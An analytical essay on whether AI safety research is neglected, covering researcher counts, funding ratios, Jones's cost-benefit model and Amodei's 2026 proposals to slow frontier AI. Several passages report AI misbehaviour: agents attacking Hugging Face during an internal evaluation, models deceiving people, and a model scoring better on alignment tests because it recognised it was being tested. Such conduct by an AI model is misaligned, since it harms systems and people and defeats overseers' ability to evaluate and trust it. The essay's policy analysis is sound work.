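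An earlier essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, made the same complaint. It counted about 300 alignment researchers in the world and about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team. It accepted that RLHF worked fairly well for the models of the time but argued that the method would probably fail for superhuman ones.

#### A few hundred people

The most detailed reply in the *PSA* thread estimated that "probably a few hundred" people were doing "direct alignment work". The reply counted research on scalable oversight, interpretability, how training generalises to new situations, and tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. Its author expected many lessons from this research to remain important for more capable systems, and thought incremental methods might align systems slightly more capable than people, which could then help align the next generation.

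Judging by the content of two comments in the thread, Christiano probably wrote the longer reply. Its writer defends ARC, claims a deep understanding of scalable alignment and uses the phrase "indefinitely scalable", which fits Christiano. In the other comment, someone also defending ARC quotes "me from 10 years ago", and the quoted passage comes from Christiano's 2016 essay on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works.

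Christiano's background is relevant to how much weight his reply deserves. He is ARC's executive director, previously ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and co-wrote the 2017 paper that developed RLHF, so he has a reason to think well of incremental methods. But Nguyen and Barnett had put ARC first on their list, and widening that list did not make his own organisation look more special.

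The reply also agrees with part of the complaint. It says there is "a real chance" that other methods will break down during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. It also says that machine-learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists underrate foundational work and indefinitely scalable methods. Someone could therefore accept the figure of a few hundred and still want the next researcher to go to ARC.

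#### Why the methods might not carry over

Another commenter explained the likely reasoning behind the original list but doubted some of it. Aligning a superintelligence may be so different from aligning current models that success with one is little evidence of success with the other. People trying to align current models will also favor whatever works best now, and the easiest methods may work only on weak models. Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be one such method.

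Some participants also rejected trial and error as a way to learn about superintelligence. One argued that experiments would require building the system that might kill everyone, so theory was the better choice even if it would probably fail. Others replied that people canned food about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked, and built steam engines about a century before thermodynamics. But a commenter pointed out that failures in such cases were survivable for humanity, citing an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory that killed five people.

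People outside the thread also disagree about how many chances there will be to learn from failure. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than expected because people can "fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, since models are expensive to build and progress has been smooth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, still fears there won't be enough time to learn this way.

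#### Definitions and facts

Whether work on current models should be called "alignment" and where "direct" work ends are questions of definition that no experiment could settle. The boundary in the original post was also hard to apply consistently. One commenter asked why ARC's ambitious form of interpretability counted when research that built on existing interpretability methods did not. Another made the same point about Google DeepMind's work on debate, which is not indefinitely scalable and only supplies a reward for training.

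A third commenter noted that "aligning superintelligence" could mean finding a method that works for a system of any capability, or one that need only work for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then develop ways to align their successors. The second task may be much easier. Researchers working towards it would count as working on aligning superintelligence only under the second definition.

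How many people do each kind of work is a factual question. The original list seems to have been incomplete even by its own criteria, since readers named several other groups that said they were working on the problem. A survey of each organisation could improve the list if it recorded what each person worked on and assigned labels afterwards.

One researcher responded to the post with a table that matched existing research agendas to open problems. Four problems seemed to be getting little work, including how an AI system could trust a successor that it cannot fully verify. The researcher warned that an empty cell might mean that a problem was neglected, that it no longer needed solving, that others used different terms for it, or that the table was wrong. He revised the table in August 2026 after feedback. A table of agendas also doesn't show whether one researcher or 100 are working on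 a problem.

Whether incremental methods will carry over to superintelligence is also a factual question, but nobody can test it directly yet. Experiments on existing models give mixed evidence. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over to somewhat larger models, but one of Wen and colleagues' methods brought no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. Either result provides little evidence about a system that outperforms its overseers at nearly everything.

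Even if the methods can carry over, developers may apply them badly. One researcher thought it 70 to 80 per cent likely that existing methods could in principle scale to broadly superhuman AI, but still considered an AI takeover fairly likely because developers might not implement them well enough. On that view, the neglected work may be applying known methods carefully, which a count of scalable and incremental research would leave out.

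The factual question matters far more to a funder than the definition. Suppose 50 people work on indefinitely scalable methods and 300 on incremental ones. If nothing carries over, only the 50 contribute to aligning superintelligence, and one more person increases the effort by 2 per cent. If everything carries over, all 350 contribute and one more adds about 0.3 per cent. If an incremental researcher contributes a fifth as much as one working on scalable methods, the effective total is

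$50 + 0.2 \times 300 = 110$

and one more person on scalable methods adds 0.9 per cent. The estimate of neglectedness varies sevenfold between the extremes, and does not depend on whether anyone calls the 300 "alignment researchers". To compare the two kinds of work, a funder would also have to estimate how much progress each extra person could make, since a neglected method that never works is not worth staffing.

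## Judging whether the total effort is enough

A funder could divide effort perfectly among the problems and still provide far too little in total. People who think this is happening often compare safety research with the AI industry. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. Safety research funding from outside the AI companies totals $1.3 billion to $2.1 billion for the same year, so the four companies planned to spend roughly 350 to 560 times as much. A 2023 version of the argument compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 machine-learning researchers.

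These ratios give some indication of the industry's priorities, but they don't measure whether the safety effort is large enough. The two sums cover different things. Much of the $725 billion pays for data centres and chips, which serve customers and can also run safety experiments, while the smaller sum leaves out the companies' own safety research. The ratio can also change without any change in the risk. If the four companies cancelled half their data centres for storing customers' files, safety's share of the total would rise with no additional research.

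A small share of spending can still be enough. An airport spends far less on its fire crew than on its terminals, but if the crew can already reach every part of the runway in two minutes, doubling its budget might not save any more lives. The right amount of safety research depends on how much risk the next dollar or researcher would remove.

### An economist's estimate

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what similar caution would imply for AI. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita (about $85,000).

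That is the value of removing the risk completely, and spending may remove only a little of it. Jones therefore works out the best share of GDP to spend, $s$, from

$\dfrac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$

where $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, $\delta$ is the risk of extinction, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. He takes $\eta$ to be 0.01, which he calls plausible but does not measure. He sets the risk at 1 per cent, and $v$ at 180, which is $10 million divided by consumption of $56,000 a year. The right-hand side is then 1.8 per cent, so the best share of GDP is slightly below that.

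His full model allows for diminishing returns:

$\delta(x) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi e^{-kx}\right]$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\varphi$ is the share of it that spending could remove, $x$ is the amount spent and $k$ measures how well spending works. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years and half of it is avoidable. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent.

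Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in a third. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones repeats that spending at least 1 per cent is justified in most cases, even if people care nothing for future generations. He was less definite about the exact figure when Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school.

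#### A problem with the units

The baseline recommendation in the March 2025 draft, to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of ten years, would cost more than the benefit is worth. Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at 60 per cent of one year's GDP. The recommended spending would total 158 per cent of a year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk.

Comparing the costs and benefits in dollars gives the same answer. On the baseline assumptions, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person but would cost about $85,000.

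The draft seems to measure the value of life in single years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, which makes the spending look ten times cheaper than it is. If so, the amount it recommends for a given risk would be right for a risk ten times as large. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year would make sense for a risk of 10 per cent, and the best amount for a risk of 1 per cent would be zero. The simulations use the same method, so their spending estimates would also be too high.

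The table gives the best share of GDP to spend each year for ten years, after correcting the units. It varies the two inputs that matter most, the size of the risk and how well spending works, and keeps Jones's other baseline assumptions.

| Share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | 1% risk | 2% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 8.3% | 15.8% |
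| 80% | 0 | 3.7% | 8.8% | 12.5% |

The best amount to spend can therefore range from nothing to a sixth of the economy, depending on inputs that informed people disagree about. The median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey put the risk at 10 per cent, although that question set no ten-year limit. At 10 per cent, the best amount in every row is far more than anyone spends now. The last column also shows that better methods can reduce the best amount, because people can stop spending sooner when each dollar removes more of the risk.

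Correcting the simpler equation reduces the recommended spending from 1.8 to about 0.18 per cent of GDP a year. For the United States, that is around $50 billion, still more than 20 times this year's outside funding for safety research. At a 1 per cent risk, the recommended spending is above zero under the simpler equation but zero under the corrected full model, because they make different assumptions about how well spending works. Nobody has measured how well it works, so Jones's model is more useful for showing what people need to find out than for setting a budget.

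Valuing future generations would raise all the figures. In one variation, Jones gives some weight to a future population the size of today's, and even a 1 per cent risk then justifies spending a few per cent of GDP. However, Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, warn that an argument based on the interests of future people would justify reducing the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is a better guide for democratic governments and already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

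### The case for a larger effort

Economists have a reason to expect too little safety research, whatever the exact size of the risk. A company pays the full cost of its research but would bear only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose a $5 billion project would reduce the chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion by 0.1 percentage points, saving the world $10 billion on average. A company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, can lose at most its own value, so the project is worth at most $1.5 billion to its shareholders, who would turn it down. Jones thinks the industry's choices are almost certainly inefficient for this reason, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research.

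*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for US National Science Foundation grantees and others in the field, similarly argues that industry gives safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, so the subject is especially suitable for government-funded academic research. Most participants were academics who could hope to receive such funding, but their argument does not depend on that. The argument is weakest for faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot inventing legal cases, because companies can make money by fixing them.

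The shortage may also explain why researchers have not solved alignment. In 2023, some people who wanted a larger effort pointed out that the work done on alignment until then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment was little evidence that nobody could. They called for billion-dollar projects modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Some of the money has since arrived, and Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The argument about past failure is weaker now that the field has more people and better models to study, but it still applies somewhat to indefinitely scalable methods, which few people work on.

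#### Setting aside a third

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Present effort seems far below that. By Glass.ai's count, safety staff were at most 3.4 per cent of employees at four leading companies, though this is a share of all employees rather than of the research budget.

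A fixed share cannot be the best amount every year, because the value of additional spending changes. Spending a third of the budget on safety could be too much when nobody has a promising idea and too little when dangerous systems are close. The proposal makes more sense as a way for rivals to cooperate. A company that does this alone may fall behind, but it loses much less if every competitor has to do the same.

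The rule would need a strict definition of safety spending. A company with a research budget of $9 billion would have to spend $3 billion on safety. If it already spent $2 billion on RLHF and called all of it safety research, it would need to add only $1 billion. OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power shows how much trouble an undefined percentage can cause.

### Reasons to spend less, or to wait

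#### The risk may be smaller

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. They expect it to change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. People would then have time to notice and correct failures with ordinary safeguards, such as audits and strict limits on what a system may do. In Jones's model, this would mean a lower risk, and a low enough risk justifies no extra spending.

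Slow adoption offers less protection against systems that developers run themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so no customer had to adopt them first. But people stopped the agents and nobody was hurt, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

A planner who mostly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor may still have reason to spend money on safety. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they are right and the risk is negligible, and a 10 per cent chance that the risk is 20 per cent. Her overall estimate is then 2 per cent. In the corrected model, a risk of that size would justify spending 3.7 per cent of GDP a year if spending worked very well, and nothing if it worked only moderately well. A sceptic should therefore want small, cheap projects that test whether safety methods work before anyone funds them at scale. The safeguards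 that Narayanan and Kapoor favour also need research.

#### Present harms may lose out

AI already affects who gets a job interview or a loan. Roytburg and Miller describe an objection they call the Distraction Argument. Its proponents argue that talent, funding and attention are limited, so concentrating on unlikely catastrophes takes them away from work on harms that people, especially in marginalised communities, suffer today. They say this delays justice for these people until researchers have dealt with a speculative danger.

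The objection is right about any budget that safety and ethics research share, such as a research council's single programme on responsible AI. But the two fields do not share most of their money, and a philanthropist worried about extinction would probably not otherwise fund research on biased loan decisions. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more conference papers purely about ethics than purely about safety, so safety had not crowded ethics out of the literature. Either field could also grow considerably by attracting some of the many AI researchers who work on neither.

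Some work helps with both kinds of harm. A tool that reveals why a model rejected a loan application might also help researchers find out why a model sabotaged a program. A funder who wants to avoid the conflict could prioritize such tools, but would still have to divide the rest of the budget between ethics and safety.

#### Money may not be the main shortage

UK AISI and Resolution both report a shortage of senior researchers, which money cannot fix quickly because experience takes years to gain. Some people in the field also doubt that adding researchers brings progress. They argue that a company with a hard technical problem assigns its best people to it, not 10,000 people. They also worry that people in large groups copy one another's ideas, and that newcomers take up the time of the researchers most likely to make a discovery.

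This limits how quickly funding can usefully grow. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written with help from AI, uses Jones's paper to claim that the field has less than a thousandth of the money it should have. The post puts 1 per cent of American GDP at about $290 billion a year. Divided among roughly 1,000 technical researchers, that would be $290 million each, which they could not spend well, however large the field should eventually be.

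Money is still short in some places. The Alignment Project funded fewer than one applicant in ten. Some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak, but probably not all. OpenAI's Superalignment team had researchers and ideas but could not get enough computing power. Extra funding would probably do the most good where people are ready to start work, or where it pays experienced researchers to supervise others.

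#### Safety research may speed up AI

Jones assumes that spending can only lower the risk. But RLHF made chatbots much easier to sell as well as easier to control. This attracted more investment in AI and may have brought dangerous systems closer.

One reply is that companies would have found the commercially useful methods anyway. This is plausible for RLHF, since a product that ignores its users' instructions is hard to sell, but in that case safety funders didn't need to pay for it. Projects with little commercial use would be a better choice. For example, a test that reveals a model's hidden goals adds less to its capabilities than a new way of training it to write code. The objection is therefore more a reason to change what funders pay for than to reduce the total.

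#### Later work may achieve more

If AI systems can soon do much of the research, a funder might do better to wait. Suppose AI tools will make each researcher five times as productive in two years. A dollar spent then would buy five times as much work, so waiting would be better on average unless the results had more than an 80 per cent chance of coming too late.

The comparison assumes that later research does not depend on earlier work. Anthropic's automated researchers succeeded on problems for which people had already chosen the failures, validated the benchmarks and written the rules. Funders who waited might have powerful tools in two years but no reliable way to check the tools' results. Training supervisors and setting up organisations also takes years. Funding therefore seems most urgent for test beds, training and ways of checking results, and less urgent for routine experiments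 that agents will soon run cheaply. The same tools also speed up AI development, so researchers may have less time to benefit from them than they expect.

### Slowing AI development

If safety research is behind, people can also close the gap by slowing the development of more capable systems. With 1,000 technical researchers, a two-year delay would give the field another 2,000 researcher-years without the need to hire or train new people. Doubling the field would also add 2,000 researcher-years over two years, but the newcomers would be less experienced.

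Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted a version of this idea in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, so progress had become much faster since roughly the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as the group that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over large numbers of computers across the internet.

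Dario Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He compares studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a lot more from them. He believes even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wants companies to use the time for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability and testing.

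Amodei proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators immediately.

If AI can cure diseases, delaying it means that some people will die whom an earlier cure would have saved. In one model, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends that model by adding the option of pausing deployment of advanced AI to work on safety. It also allows the economy to grow in other ways, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

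#### How much time the plan would gain

Amodei followed this up on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for a law. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. One principle is a speed limit, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next generation, except for safety work (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). An agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei does not suggest values for these thresholds.

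It would take between four and twelve such waiting periods in a row to provide the extra year or two he wanted in September. The periods would help less if companies kept improving their models by other means in the meantime. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, calls the periods too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He thinks nothing in the proposal would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today.

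Anthropic has also slowed down slightly on its own. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It is also moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens already moved. Glass.ai found only 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, so this could roughly double the number. But many of the new staff come from teams that build models, and some will work on security, so the company will not have twice as much alignment research.

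#### Who sets the pace

Some critics object less to slowing down than to letting the industry decide how. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that AI companies should regulate themselves. A slowdown that froze every company's position would benefit whichever one was ahead. In his second essay, Amodei partly answers these concerns by asking for binding laws.

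Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the proposals, says Anthropic should be judged by its actions. He says the only federal bill the company had supported included none of the proposals. Common Dreams reports that the industry drafted this bill, which would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. If Anthropic now lobbies for a strong bill, that will be better evidence of its intentions than either essay.

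Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum and let states set stricter rules. He is more critical of Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front so that rivals will copy its safety practices, because rivals also have to build more capable systems to keep up, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until federal rules are in place.

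A slowdown also needs cooperation from people who may not want one. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese critics called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei answers that American companies have enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If he is wrong, a delay in the United States would give safety researchers less time than it appears to.

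Even a willing regulator would need good evaluations. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a new model may become, so approving models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed much less misaligned behaviour in its alignment tests than earlier models did, partly because it could recognise that it was being tested. A regulator who relied on those tests could have thought the model safer than it was.
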